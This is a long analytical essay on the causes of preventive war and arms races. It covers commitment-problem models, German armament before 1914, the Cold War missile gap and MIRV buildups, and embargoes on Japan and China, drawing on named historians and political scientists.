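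More generally, let *p* be one state's chance of winning, and let *c* and *d* be the costs of war to that state and its opponent, measured as shares of the territory. Both states prefer peace if the first receives a share between *p* − *c* and *p* + *d*. This range exists whenever war is costly, however unequal the two sides are.

James Fearon's "Rationalist Explanations for War" (1995) and Robert Powell's "War as a Commitment Problem" (2006) explain why states may still fail to reach such a settlement. Suppose the territory yields 100 in each of two decades, and the winner of a war keeps it throughout. The stronger state has an 80 per cent chance of winning now but only a 20 per cent chance in the second decade. Its options are as follows.

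| Declining state's option | First decade | Second decade | Cost of war | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fight now | 80 | 80 | 10 | 150 |
| Accept the most generous deal the rival would keep | 100 | 30 | 0 | 130 |
| Receive 80 in both decades, if the rival kept its word | 80 | 80 | 0 | 160 |

The 30 in the second row comes from the rival's later strength. By the second decade the rival can expect 80 − 10 = 70 from a war, so it will never leave the declining state more than 30. Even if the rival gives up the whole territory for the first decade, the declining state gets only 100 + 30 = 130 in total and does better by fighting at once.

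Both states would prefer the deal in the last row to war now. The declining state would receive 160 instead of 150, and the rival would receive 40 (20 a decade) instead of 2 × 20 − 10 = 30. But once the rival is strong, it will want at least 70 for the second decade, not the 20 it agreed to. Its leaders may sincerely intend to keep the promise today, but they face what is called the commitment problem, because they cannot bind themselves or their successors and no court can enforce the deal.

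The shift leads to war only if it is large and fast. If the declining state still had a 70 per cent chance of winning in the second decade, a war then would be worth 60 to it, so the rival would have to leave it at least that much. The rival could therefore prevent war by conceding slightly more than 90 in the first decade, and still do better than by fighting.

In Van Evera's example from 1930s Palestine, Arab and Zionist leaders could not reach a settlement partly because the Arab leaders expected the Zionists to break it once the Jewish population had grown. Tojo likewise feared in September 1941 that the United States would use an agreement to gain strength and then attack Japan. Restraint by the declining state would not have removed either fear, because both concerned what the other side would do once it was stronger.

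The numerical example does not explain why the balance shifts. The cause may be the rival's faster economic growth, which its leaders can hardly promise to stop, or an arms programme, which they chose to begin.

### When the rival chooses whether to arm

Debs and Monteiro (2014), in *Known Unknowns*, model that choice. The rival first decides whether to fund a programme that will make it much stronger later. The other state then receives information about this decision, which may be incomplete, and either offers a settlement or attacks before the programme is finished. If it can see the decision perfectly, there is peace, because the rival knows that a programme large enough to transform the balance of power would provoke an attack and so does not start one.

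Using the earlier figures, suppose the rival's rise from a 20 to an 80 per cent chance of victory depends on a programme that costs it 15. If the programme stays secret until the second decade, it raises what the rival could then expect from a war from 10 to 70, a gain much larger than the cost. If the other state sees the programme at the start, it attacks, because fighting gives it 150 and the best deal only 130. The rival can expect 30 from that war, less the 15 it has already spent. It would have done better not to arm, since any settlement it accepted would have been worth at least 30.

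Some programmes are not worth their cost to the rival even if nobody threatens to attack. Debs and Monteiro's 2013 online appendix gives the condition as δ[*w*(1) − *w*(0)] ≤ *k*, where *w*(1) and *w*(0) are what the rival could expect from war with and without having armed, and *k* is the cost of the programme. The factor δ is smaller if the rival cares less about the future. With the figures above and δ equal to 1, the gain is 60, so the rival would refuse any programme that cost more than that, and the threat of attack can affect its decision only on programmes that cost less.

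Secrecy brings back the danger of war. A rival that expects to escape detection may arm, hoping to finish before the other state can respond. The other state knows this, so it may attack on suspicion, and its suspicion may be wrong. The American invasion of Iraq in 2003, over weapons programmes that turned out not to exist, fits this pattern. In *When Do Power Shifts Lead to War*, Monteiro adds that economic growth rarely shifts power far and fast enough to cause preventive war, and that most shifts that do so come from military investment. If so, a government can in principle prevent many of the shifts it fears by threatening to respond to them.

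The same threat that frightens one rival into arming may persuade another that arming is too dangerous, which is a serious problem for the claim that threatening policies tend to provoke buildups. Historians can also easily miss the cases where a threat prevented a buildup. A buildup that followed a threat leaves ships and budgets behind, but a programme that a government never began because it feared attack may leave only the minutes of a cabinet meeting, or no record at all. The known cases may therefore make threats look more provocative than they were.

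The threat works only under fairly strict conditions. The threatening state must be able to attack successfully without suffering more harm than it would accept, which is rarely possible against a large or nuclear-armed rival. The rival must also expect to be left alone if it does not arm. If it thinks an attack is coming anyway, the threat gives it one more reason to arm, and to do so secretly. Open hostility combined with poor intelligence could provoke the programme the threat was supposed to stop.

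### Doubts about windows

Even if a state did provoke its rival, the resulting window may matter less than Van Evera believes, and he cites several sceptics himself. The historian Marc Trachtenberg reports that diplomatic historians have generally given fear of a worsening military balance "at best a very marginal role" in the outbreak of wars. The political scientist Richard Ned Lebow questioned in a 1984 article whether states act on such windows at all. Yet Lebow had found in an earlier book, which Van Evera also cites, that expected decline was a major motive for states that began several dangerous crises. Both can be true if decline makes governments take greater risks but seldom makes them choose war outright, as with the United States in the early 1950s.

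If Organski and Kugler are right that the rising state is more likely to start a war, a worried government should focus less on its own temptation to attack early and more on what the rival will do once it has caught up. Who provoked the rival's growth would still matter.

Arms races and wars may also have a common cause. Besides mutual hostility, Van Evera points to easy conquest, which he argues makes states arm more intensively and makes preventive war more attractive. Two states that both believe conquest is easy might therefore build weapons and then fight, even though neither buildup provoked the other. If one had cancelled its programme, both would still have held the belief that made them dangerous.

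### Where the two positions part

The dispute over whether states provoke rival buildups or rivals would build anyway is mostly about what the rival wanted before the policy began. A threatening policy gives a rival that mainly wanted safety a new reason to arm, but if the rival already meant to expand, the policy may only make it harder to carry out a plan it would have pursued anyway. Governments cannot observe a rival's aims directly, and an ambitious rival has good reason to act friendly while it is weak. *Hedging for Better Bets* partly addresses this problem with a formal model in which a declining state limits its rival's gains through containment short of war. A hostile rival then has less to gain by pretending to cooperate, so cooperation becomes better evidence of good intentions. On this argument, a mildly unfriendly policy can make preventive war less likely, although a frightened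 rival might still respond by arming.

Analysts can also agree that the rival responded and still disagree about how much. If the rival builds 20 ships after a state passes a naval law but had already planned 15, the law provoked only five. Anyone who counts all 20 as a response assumes that the rival would have built none without the law, which is the point in dispute.

Another disagreement is over whether the policy also weakens the rival. New ships and alliances strengthen the state that acquires them but leave the rival's shipyards intact, whereas an embargo cuts off goods the rival had been getting. The rival may work much harder to replace them and still be weaker for years, because extra effort does not always raise output.

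## Arms and alliances: Germany before 1914 and the Cold War missile buildups

By the summer of 1914, German army leaders believed they could still win a European war but might not be able to in two or three years. They expected to face three countries, which German policy had affected differently. Britain already had the world's largest navy before Germany built a battle fleet, but it had since moved to France's side. France was enlarging its army at the same time as Germany. Russia was recovering from its 1905 defeat by Japan, in a war Germany took no part in.

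### The battle fleet and the Entente

Germany passed its first navy law in 1898. Admiral Alfred von Tirpitz ran the naval programme, and German leaders hoped a large fleet would push Britain into an alliance on German terms. By 1904 Germany had built or begun 24 modern battleships to Britain's 39, according to 1914-1918-online's *Arms race prior to 1914, armament policy*.

For several years France and Russia worried the British government more than Germany did. The Royal Navy kept its best battleships at Gibraltar and Malta in case of war with France, and Britain allied with Japan in 1902 mainly to offset Russia's squadron in the Far East. In April 1904 Britain and France settled their rivalry in North Africa, the first step towards the Entente. Britain mainly wanted to protect its empire, though it also wanted a friend against Germany. Admiral John Fisher began designing HMS *Dreadnought*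 late that year with all possible enemies in mind. When the ship entered service in December 1906, it made every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's own.

Later British shipbuilding was more clearly aimed at Germany. In 1908 David Lloyd George, the chancellor of the exchequer, told the German ambassador that every Englishman would spend "his last penny" to keep British naval supremacy. *Arms Races in International Politics* (Mahnken, Maiolo and Stevenson 2016) records that Lord Esher, an influential courtier, demanded two British ships for every German one that year. Tirpitz's staff had foreseen this kind of reaction. In January 1907 his adviser Eduard Capelle argued against building faster because Germany "would be tarred with the stigma of starting an arms race".

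Germany narrowed Britain's lead in large warships between 1904 and 1914, though Britain stayed well ahead. In 1904 Germany had 62 per cent as many battleships as Britain. By 1914 it had 26 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers built or planned, 70 per cent of Britain's 37. Over roughly the same decade, German spending on shipbuilding rose by 131 per cent and British spending by 38 per cent.

Germany lost more when Britain stopped being neutral. In 1904 Germany, Austria-Hungary and Italy had 34 battleships between them, France and Russia had 39, and Britain belonged to neither side. In 1914 Germany and its two allies expected to have 44 dreadnoughts and battle cruisers by 1916–17, against 57 for Britain, France and Russia.

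German diplomacy did much to bring this about. In 1905, while Russia was busy fighting Japan, Germany demanded rights in Morocco, which Britain had accepted as a French sphere of influence. Germany wanted to humiliate France and show Britain that it had picked a weak partner. Instead, British and French staff officers began planning how to get a British army across the Channel, and the Admiralty drew up its first operational plans for a war against Germany. Britain settled its disputes with Russia in central Asia in 1907, largely to protect India. After Germany sent a gunboat to Morocco in 1911, the British and French navies agreed that in a war Britain would guard the Channel while France took main responsibility for the Mediterranean.

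Britain had imperial reasons to make its agreements of 1904 and 1907, and it might well have signed both even if Tirpitz had not expanded the German navy. The joint military planning is much harder to explain without Germany's conduct. German policy probably turned a set of colonial bargains into something close to an alliance.

In 1909 Germany offered to slow its shipbuilding if Britain promised to stay neutral in any war on the Continent, and talks in 1912 failed over the same demand. British ministers thought such a promise would allow Germany to defeat France and Russia. If Germany had wanted only to be safe from the Royal Navy, it could have settled for fewer British ships, so the demand suggests that it wanted more. By October 1913 Tirpitz feared that the whole fleet policy had been "in vain". His shipbuilding budget had fallen by 15 per cent since 1911 because the army needed the money.

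### The armies

The land race had more to do with the timing of the war. Stevenson (2016), in *Land armaments in Europe, 1866-1914*, writes that continental armies hardly grew in the first decade of the twentieth century. France cut military service from three years to two in 1905. Germany's war ministry opposed a larger army because it feared that expansion would lower the quality of the troops and make them less reliable against unrest at home. Russia could not threaten central Europe because its army had been beaten and its peasants were in revolt, and this weakened the case in Berlin and Vienna for larger armies.

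Russia's recovery ended this lull. After 1909 a run of good harvests filled the treasury and calmed the countryside, and the government spent much of the money on its forces. In 1910 it reorganised the army so that units could call up their reservists faster. Stevenson considers this reform the best candidate for the "starting pistol" of the race. The reform's designers wanted an army that could fight in any direction. They moved troops back from the western tip of Russian Poland, and their war plan that year was cautious and defensive, but observers in Berlin and Vienna focused on the faster mobilisation.

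When Austria-Hungary annexed Bosnia in 1908, Russia backed Serbia's protests until Germany forced Russia to back down the following spring. According to Stevenson, this humiliation pushed Russian leaders towards rearmament and the 1910 reform. But Russian army spending had already risen from £39 million in 1904 to £54 million in 1908, so German pressure probably sped up a recovery that had begun without it.

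In the winter after the Moroccan crisis of 1911, Germany decided to put its army ahead of its navy, partly because the navy had been of so little use for applying political pressure. It passed an army law in May 1912. That October, Serbia, Montenegro and their allies attacked the Ottoman Empire, and their gains exposed Austria-Hungary's southern border. Russia kept in uniform 350,000 conscripts who would normally have gone home. Germany responded to the crisis with a second and much larger army bill, the most expensive in its history. On 6 March 1913, less than a week later according to Mental Floss' *The Arms Race Shifts into High Gear*, the French premier asked parliament to restore three-year service. Russia's legislature gave final approval to the "Great Programme", a four-year expansion of the army, on 7 July 1914.

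The peacetime strengths below come from 1914-1918-online, which takes them largely from the historian David Herrmann and from Stevenson. They are rounded to the nearest thousand, and the Russian figure for 1914 is the 1913 figure.

| Army | 1904 | 1911 | 1914 | Planned for 1917 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Germany | 607,000 | 613,000 | 811,000 | no further law |
| Austria-Hungary | 362,000 | 353,000 | 494,000 | not given |
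| France | 575,000 | 594,000 | 850,000 | not given |
| Russia | 1,100,000 | 1,345,000 | 1,300,000 | 1,885,000 |

Stevenson attributes the French law to the German one. However, a government could hardly have prepared such a bill from scratch in less than a week, so French officials must either have known what was coming or have already wanted longer service. Some evidence supports the second possibility. French army spending rose by 45 per cent between 1904 and 1911, while the German army barely grew. By 1911–12 the French general staff was becoming more confident of victory, and it wanted more trained men for a new plan to attack Germany at the start of a war. But the public justification for the law was to protect the frontier garrisons from a surprise attack, and voters disliked longer service. Parliament probably would not have reversed the 1905 reform without a German bill to point to.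 Germany seems to have hastened the French expansion and may have made it politically possible.

The Great Programme owed less to the German laws, which gave Russia a further reason to expand but probably not the main one. Russia had money, had recently been humiliated, and had an ally that wanted it to attack Germany early in a war. In 1912 it had already replaced its cautious war plan with one for invading both Germany and Austria-Hungary. In December 1913 it agreed with France to build railways that by 1917–18 would carry its mobilised divisions to the front up to 30 per cent faster. Herrmann dates the whole race to 1912, when Russia appeared to be regaining its ability to fight.

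Stevenson concludes from parliamentary debates and secret files that by 1913 governments were reacting mainly to foreign threats and crises, and less to new technology or pressure from arms firms. He also warns that the idea of action and reaction explains little by itself, because it does not account for how a race begins.

Troop numbers allow a rough test of whether the army laws backfired. Germany and Austria-Hungary together had 0.50 soldiers for every French and Russian soldier in 1911, and 0.61 in 1914. If they had added no more men and France had stayed at its 1914 level, Russia's Great Programme would have lowered the ratio to 0.48 in 1917. A delayed response by rivals produces this kind of rise and fall, which here ends slightly below the 1911 ratio.

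To judge the army laws fairly, one must compare 1917 with and without them. If the whole French increase was a response to the laws but the whole Russian increase was coming anyway, then without the laws Germany and Austria-Hungary would have had only 0.39 soldiers for each opposing one. In that case, the laws helped them considerably. The laws left them worse off only if more than five-sixths of the Russian increase was also a response. These peacetime headcounts leave out reserves, guns and the speed of mobilisation, but they still suggest that Germany's army laws were a less harmful mistake than its diplomacy over Morocco.

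### "The sooner, the better"

In March 1914 General Moltke told the chancellor, Theobald von Bethmann Hollweg, that the army was in a relatively strong position. Germany had already put most of its 1913 law into force. France had called up two new groups of conscripts at once to lengthen service, so two-thirds of its soldiers were raw. It also lacked a good modern rifle and enough heavy artillery. Germany's advantages would shrink as the French reforms took effect by 1916 and the Russian railways and new divisions by 1917–18. Belgium was also strengthening the garrisons at Liège and Namur, fortresses that Germany had to seize quickly to invade France by its planned route.

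Germany could not easily respond by expanding its army again. It had paid for the 1913 law with a one-off tax on wealth that needed Socialist votes, and by May 1914 it was clear that parliament would not fund another increase. Early in June Moltke repeated that Germany was ready and that "the sooner" war came, the better. In July the Saxon military attaché reported him as saying that Germany would "never again find a situation as favorable as now", before France and Russia had finished expanding their armies. Germany had provoked the French expansion more clearly than the Russian one.

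Bethmann Hollweg was more hesitant. Van Evera quotes him as saying on 6 July that if war had to come, it was better "now than in one or two years' time", and argues that he thought the window large enough to justify risking a European war but too small to justify starting one deliberately. Early in 1918, Bethmann Hollweg conceded that the war had been a preventive one "in a certain sense". Stevenson calls the arms race a necessary condition for the war but not a sufficient explanation of it, and he doubts that German leaders had armed to bring one about.

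The race also changed how France and Russia behaved. In 1905 the French premier dismissed his foreign minister rather than resist Germany, and in 1909 Russia gave way over Bosnia. By 1914 both felt strong enough to risk a war. Germany's earlier threats had worked partly because its opponents were weak, and those threats gave them a reason to become stronger.

Van Evera calls Germany's window "unreal" because he thinks Germany exaggerated what an attacking army could do, but Stevenson thinks Germany's advantage really was shrinking. The two views are compatible if the balance of forces was turning against Germany but France and Russia would have struggled to conquer it even in 1917.

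Stevenson describes an earlier case in which the cause of the rival buildup is much clearer. Prussia reformed its army in the 1860s to strengthen its position generally, and beat Austria in 1866. Napoleon III had felt unable to intervene in that war, and within months he demanded a larger French army. France made a million new rifles that were better than Prussia's. By 1870 Prussia's chief of staff, Moltke's uncle, thought it wiser to fight at once than to let the French add more men and modernise their weapons. The French programme was plainly a response to Prussia, but it had done little to reduce Prussia's advantage, and Prussia and its German allies easily won the war that followed.

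### The missile gap and Cuba

The United States was never behind in the first round of the missile race, but it feared Soviet weapons that did not exist. The Soviet Union tested an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), which could reach the United States from Soviet territory, in August 1957 and launched the first satellite that October. Late that year, the US Air Force expected 500 Soviet ICBMs by 1960 and the CIA expected 100, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Missile Gap Myth and Its Progeny*. Other forecasts ran to 1,000 or 1,500 in the early 1960s. The Soviet Union had deployed two by the end of 1960, and its first-generation force never exceeded four launchers at a single site.

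In a 1960 report, American analysts admitted that they had "no direct evidence" of how fast the Soviet Union was making missiles. Many estimates were also based on what Soviet factories could produce rather than what Soviet leaders were likely to order. The Air Force, which wanted missiles of its own, gave the highest estimates, and John F. Kennedy used them in his 1960 presidential campaign.

Nikita Khrushchev, the Soviet leader, had encouraged the mistake by boasting that Soviet factories were turning out missiles "like sausages". When his son asked why, he answered that the number did not matter so long as "Americans believed in our power". An ordinary arms programme gives the state that begins it some weapons before its rival responds. Khrushchev's boasts gave Washington a reason to build missiles without adding anything to Soviet strength.

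It is uncertain how much the false gap added to the American programme. Gresham reports that Robert McNamara, Kennedy's secretary of defense, wanted to match his missile force to the Soviet one and had to rely on inflated estimates. The United States eventually built 1,000 silos for its Minuteman missiles. But a talking paper in the CIA's *History of the 'Missile Gap'* (1968) argues that the intelligence estimates contributed to the crisis without causing it. The new administration also kept building after it learned, within months, that there was no gap. In a secretly recorded conversation with Kennedy, played at the JFK Library's *50th Anniversary of the Missile Gap Controversy*, McNamara called the gap a "myth" that had done great harm.

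Some American analysts expected their own country's missiles to prompt Soviet ones. Their *National Intelligence Estimate*, a secret paper from before 1961 later published by the State Department's Office of the Historian, predicted that the American silos due after 1961 would cause a "steep increase in Soviet ICBM requirements". They reasoned that the Soviet Union would need many more missiles if it wanted to threaten those silos or be sure of retaliating after an attack from them.

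By 1962 the Soviet Union was well behind the United States and falling further behind. American satellites had exposed Khrushchev's bluff, and in October 1961 Washington announced that its force was much stronger. The Soviet Union had many missiles with ranges of 700 and 1,100 nautical miles, which could hit Western Europe but could not reach the United States from Soviet soil. The longer-range ones could reach it from Cuba. Khrushchev also wanted to protect Cuba, which the United States had helped exiles invade in 1961, and he resented the American missiles in Turkey. Still, putting missiles in Cuba offered a quick and cheap way to narrow a gap that his own boasts had helped create. The deployment fits Van Evera's claim that declining states take greater diplomatic risks, and it brought the two countries close to nuclear war.

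The Soviet ICBM force then grew from a handful to 1,254 by 1970, by Podvig's count. Fear of the United States probably played a part. In the National Security Archive's *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure*, former officials recalled studying satellite photographs of the American silos, which looked poorly protected and stood close together. The high command concluded that the silos would not survive a Soviet attack, so the missiles in them must be meant for a first strike.

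But some Soviet buildup was coming before the Kennedy programme could have had any effect. American intelligence judged in 1961 that Soviet leaders had decided to make do with a few clumsy first-generation missiles while they hurried to develop a smaller, better one. It expected the Soviet Union to have 75 to 125 launchers by mid-1963. The American buildup did not give the Soviet Union the idea of building a large missile force, but it may have raised the eventual number of missiles or made the buildup happen sooner, which would also fit the underestimates that Wohlstetter later found in American forecasts.

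### Several warheads on one missile

The next round began when engineers learned to put several warheads on one missile and aim each at a separate target, a system known as MIRV (multiple independently targetable re-entry vehicles). The United States deployed its first MIRVed missiles in 1970, and by the middle of the decade its land-based missiles carried about 2,200 warheads.

The United States made no serious attempt to ban MIRVs, multiple warheads on a single missile that can each be aimed at a different target. Its April 1970 proposal for a ban required on-site inspections that the Soviet Union was almost certain to refuse. The Soviet Union offered to ban production but not testing, which would have allowed it to catch up with the American tests. The arms agreement the two countries signed in 1972 did not limit MIRVs.

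The Soviet Union deployed its own MIRVed missiles from 1974. They were larger than the American ones and could carry more warheads, so the Soviet Union gained more from MIRVs. It was soon adding about 500 land-based warheads a year, and by 1978–79 it had more than 3,000 on nearly 500 MIRVed missiles. The United States had a lead of about four years, then fell behind in land-based warheads, but its submarines and bombers still gave it more strategic warheads overall.

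MIRVs mattered because they could let an attacker destroy more missiles than it used. Planners usually assumed that destroying a silo reliably would take two warheads. An attacker with one warhead per missile would therefore use two missiles to destroy one, while a missile with ten warheads could threaten five silos. In the late 1970s American analysts warned on this basis that the Soviet Union could soon destroy about 90 per cent of America's ICBMs with 210 of its own 1,400. Those 210 missiles would carry 2,100 warheads, enough for two on each of the 1,000 Minuteman silos. According to Podvig's figures, the Soviet Union did not have that many ten-warhead missiles until 1982.

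An attacker needs accurate warheads as well as enough of them, because a silo is a small and very strong target. Engineers measure accuracy by the radius of the circle around the target within which half the warheads fall. If this radius is *c*, and *r* is the greatest distance at which an explosion would still destroy the silo, one warhead has a probability *p* = 1 − 0.5^((*r*/*c*)²) of destroying it, and two independent warheads have a probability of 1 − (1 − *p*)².

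If *r* is 270 metres, an invented figure, and *c* is 250 metres, one warhead succeeds 55 per cent of the time and at least one of two succeeds 80 per cent of the time. About 200 of 1,000 silos survive. If *c* is 375 metres, the success rates fall to 30 and 51 per cent, and about 490 silos survive. An error of 125 metres in estimating the rival's accuracy can therefore change the defender's estimate of surviving missiles by more than a factor of two. The calculation leaves out missiles that fail to launch and warheads that disturb each other in flight, either of which would save more silos.

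### What the Soviet records contain

American estimates of Soviet missile accuracy contained this kind of error. In 1976 a panel of outside critics known as Team B challenged the intelligence agencies' view of Soviet accuracy, and later estimates became more alarming. When the Soviet Union began testing improved versions of its missiles in October 1977, American analysts concluded that the missiles had already reached an accuracy they had not expected until the 1980s. Podvig compared the American figures with the papers of Vitalii Kataev, who advised the Soviet leadership on the defence industry.

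| Measure | American estimate | Soviet records |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy of MIRVed missiles deployed from 1974 | 400–470 metres | 650–700 metres |
| Accuracy of improved versions deployed from 1979 | 220–280 metres | 350–430 metres |
| Blast pressure that the strongest Soviet silos could withstand | 5,000 pounds per square inch or more | 1,500 |
| Land-based warheads in the 1980s | about 10,000 by 1988 | 6,200–6,500 planned |

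Podvig concludes that the American window of vulnerability "did not exist". Besides its silo-based missiles, the United States had submarines and bombers that could, according to intelligence estimates in 1980, destroy over 70 per cent of the Soviet economy. In 1983 a presidential commission reported that a disarming Soviet attack was virtually impossible. It recommended placing the new MX missile in existing Minuteman silos, which had supposedly become too vulnerable to rely on.

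The records suggest that the Soviet Union had more to fear. In 1979 about 40 per cent of its silos could withstand no more than 150 pounds per square inch. The Soviets could have counted on about 300 ICBMs surviving an American first strike, some 40 per cent fewer than US intelligence believed. That number was about to fall as more accurate American missiles came into service.

This vulnerability helps explain what the Soviet Union was building. In the late 1960s Soviet officers, designers and party leaders argued so fiercely over missile policy that participants called the dispute the "small civil war". They had to choose between keeping a large force of exposed missiles, useful only if fired first, and building a force that could survive an attack and retaliate. They chose the second, and put missiles with multiple warheads (MIRVs) in stronger silos so that more warheads would be left to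 fire back. They also spent heavily on mobile missiles, early-warning radars and electronics that could withstand radiation. Soviet engineers developed a guided warhead that would have been much better at hitting silos, but none of the missiles deployed in the late 1970s or early 1980s carried it. A government planning a first strike would probably have given that warhead priority.

Podvig describes the Soviet buildup as only partly a reaction to the United States. He attributes its scale mainly to the inertia of the arms industry and the lack of any body able to restrain it. Soviet leaders approved three different MIRVed missiles largely to satisfy competing design bureaus and to save money on converting silos. Their plan, which dated from the "small civil war", would have stopped at 6,200 to 6,500 warheads, whereas American analysts projected steady growth.

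### Would Moscow have built MIRVs anyway?

Soviet work on MIRVed missiles began in 1969 and 1970, after the United States had started flight-testing its own in 1968 but before they entered service. These dates are consistent with Moscow responding to the tests, but it could also have been adopting an obvious improvement, since adding warheads to a missile costs far less than digging more silos.

If the United States had given up MIRVs on its own, the Soviet Union would probably still have built them. Soviet planners wanted more of their warheads to survive an American attack, and would have wanted this as long as they faced 1,000 Minuteman missiles. The design bureaus would have wanted the work in any case. American restraint might have reduced the number of Soviet MIRVs or delayed their deployment by a few years, but the documents Podvig uses contain no estimate of either effect.

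A ban that both countries kept would have removed the Soviet MIRVs along with the American ones, so the case that the United States created its own problem rests on its failure to seriously pursue a ban in 1970. Moscow might have refused any such ban while it was behind in testing, but Washington did not find out. It gave up the chance of a ban in exchange for a lead that lasted about four years.

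In the late 1970s and early 1980s the United States responded to the supposed window with a large buildup that included the MX and a more accurate submarine missile, the Trident II. Soviet leaders did not approve the two missiles that would reach an accuracy of about 220 metres until 1983, and they deployed them in silos from the late 1980s. Podvig does not say that the American programmes prompted that decision, and both Soviet missiles were also better protected against attack, which fits the older aim of retaliation. But if fear of the MX and Trident II did influence the decision, the United States helped create the threat to its silos that it had wrongly believed it already faced.

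## What happened when rivals were cut off from oil, nuclear technology and raw materials

A government that cuts off a rival's supply of a good usually hopes the rival will drop the disputed policy. The rival may instead find another supplier, learn to make the good itself, or attack while it still has enough of the good to fight with. Japan tried all three between 1937 and 1941.

### Japan's oil

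Japan bought most of its oil from the United States and knew this left it vulnerable. In 1937 it began a programme to make fuel from coal, but the programme never came close to its targets. Lehmann (2009) traces American economic pressure back to January 1932, when the United States ended loans to Japan, and rejects the view that the conflict barely affected trade until 1941.

In July 1940, a year before the oil embargo, Japan's army general staff wanted to use the war in Europe "to establish a self-sufficient economic sphere". Germany had just conquered France and the Netherlands, which could no longer defend their colonies in Indochina and the oil-rich East Indies. Japanese troops entered northern Indochina that September and southern Indochina in July 1941. The United States responded to the occupation of the south by freezing Japanese assets, and its officials applied the freeze so strictly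 that oil shipments stopped.

The embargo shortened the time Japan could wait before going to war. Its naval planners thought they had a chance of victory with half of America's naval strength, because the United States had to keep many ships in the Atlantic and would be attacking across an ocean. They expected to have 70 per cent of American strength in late 1941, 50 per cent in 1943 and 30 per cent in 1944, so American shipbuilding alone would have let them wait until about 1943. But the fleet burned oil while it waited and would need a reserve to capture the Dutch oilfields, and Van Evera puts Japan's stocks at two years' supply at most. The planners also wanted to move south in winter, when the Soviet Union could not take advantage by attacking in the north. If they missed the winter of 1941–42, they would have to wait another year while their oil ran down.

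This deadline hurried the whole government. In early September it gave itself until 10 October to decide on war. That date slipped, but in late October General Gen Sugiyama, the army chief of staff, still refused to spend "four or five days" on further study. The leaders who met to decide seem never to have seriously discussed whether Japan could win.

Both governments had made their own position worse. Japan brought on the embargo by occupying southern Indochina, and its secret shipbuilding had probably contributed to the growth of the American fleet it feared. The United States was due to finish reinforcing the Philippines early in 1942, and some of its officials wanted to delay any clash until American forces were stronger, but the embargo gave Japan a reason to strike at once. Van Evera suggests that if peace had lasted until the spring of 1942, the war might never have happened, because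 Japan's plans assumed a German victory that by then looked doubtful. But continued oil sales would have fuelled the fleet the United States expected to fight, and Japan might have used the oil to attack someone else.

### Copeland's account and its critics

The political scientist Dale Copeland makes that last possibility central to his explanation. Liberal scholars argue that trade makes war too costly, while realists argue that it makes states vulnerable and tempts them to seize what they need. The review essay *Trade Expectations and Great Power Conflict* finds considerable evidence for both views. In *Economic Interdependence and War* (2015), Copeland tries to reconcile them by looking at what leaders expect. A state that depends on trade will favour peace if it expects the trade to continue, but may choose war if it expects to be cut off.

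He illustrates the stakes with a country that produces 100 units without trade and 110 with it. If the country specialises and then loses its trading partner, its output falls to 85 because it now has the wrong industries. It therefore stands to lose 25 units, more than the 10 it gained by trading.

*Roundtable, Volume VIII, No. 11* (McAllister, Fordham and colleagues, 2016) contains three reviews of Copeland's book and his reply. Patrick Shea, one of the reviewers, objects that a country that has been cut off could rebuild its old industries and return to its earlier level of 100. Copeland answers that its neighbours might have reached 115 or 130 by then. He argues that Japan's leaders knew their country might recover from the embargo in absolute terms, but the United States and the Soviet Union had their own oil and would outgrow it in the meantime.

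Shea also questions the timing, because if fear of losing trade causes war, Japan should have attacked before the embargo, when it had more trade to lose. Copeland replies that states try to restore trade before they fight for it. Japan went through three rounds of diplomacy in 1941 and, in his account, moved definitively towards war only in late November, when it was clear that President Roosevelt would not relent.

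Copeland's explanation for Roosevelt's refusal is more controversial. He argues that Japan would have used any restored oil supply to attack the Soviet Union, which would have had to divide its forces while the German army was advancing. In his account, Roosevelt therefore kept the sanctions, knowing that they would draw Japan south. If he is right, Roosevelt accepted a war with Japan to keep Germany from dominating Eurasia, rather than blundering into an avoidable one. Shea points out that, on Copeland's own evidence, Japan became less aggressive towards the Soviet Union after the cutoff and returned to negotiations. The embargo therefore restrained Japan towards the Soviet Union, even though it also led Japan to war in the south.

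The other reviewers doubt that fear of decline explains so much. Richard Maass notes that Japan had been trying to dominate Manchuria for half a century, and he finds it hard to separate its worry about falling behind from a wish to expand. Benjamin Fordham observes that assassinations had helped produce uncompromising leaders, and that others might have chosen differently. He also criticises Copeland for studying only crises, wars and the years leading up to them. This seriously weakens any general lesson about embargoes drawn from Japan, because a country that quietly put up with one would not be in the sample.

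Japan was also unusual in having a powerful navy, a dwindling stock of fuel and a poorly defended source of more fuel within reach. An embargoed state without these conditions has much less reason to attack.

### The Soviet Union and China's bomb

The Soviet Union stopped helping China with nuclear technology in 1959 and 1960, and China could not replace that help through conquest. Shen and Xia (2012) use Chinese and Russian records in *Between Aid and Restriction* to explain why the help began and ended. Nikita Khrushchev agreed to support a civilian nuclear programme in 1954 because he wanted Mao Zedong's backing in a power struggle in Moscow. He extended the help to weapons in 1957, after Mao supported him against another challenge. Mao had always meant to use the civilian programme as a basis for weapons.

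China and the Soviet Union signed six agreements that together covered almost everything from uranium mining to test explosions. The Soviet Union supplied a research reactor and hundreds of specialists. It also sent R-2 missiles, an improved version of the German V-2 that its own forces had already retired. By July 1958, Soviet instructors had helped train 1,357 Chinese soldiers in missile technology. But Moscow let its weapons scientists discuss only a bomb design from 1951, and it did not transfer its advanced technology for enriching uranium by gaseous diffusion.

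In the summer of 1958 China shelled Jinmen, an island off the mainland coast held by Taiwan, without consulting Moscow. China then delayed giving the Soviet Union an American air-to-air missile that had landed unexploded on Chinese territory, and eventually handed it over without a crucial part of its guidance system. In June 1959 the Soviet Union broke a promise to provide a teaching model of an atomic bomb, and by August 1960 it had withdrawn its last nuclear advisers. Many Chinese projects stalled because equipment had not arrived or designs were unfinished.

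China still tested a nuclear bomb on 16 October 1964, after the Soviet Union had withdrawn its help. Shen and Xia conclude that the withdrawal may have slowed the programme considerably but did not weaken Mao's determination, and may have strengthened it. Mao already wanted a bomb while the Soviet Union was helping him, so the cutoff cannot have created the programme, though it may have made China more eager to do without foreign help. If Soviet help had continued, China would probably have had its bomb sooner.

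China could carry on after the Soviet Union recalled its engineers because it had already received so much help and kept the knowledge they had passed on. In November 1960, three months after the last advisers left, it successfully launched its first short-range ballistic missile. In this case, giving help in the 1950s did more than ending it to create the danger Moscow later faced, a hostile neighbour with nuclear weapons.

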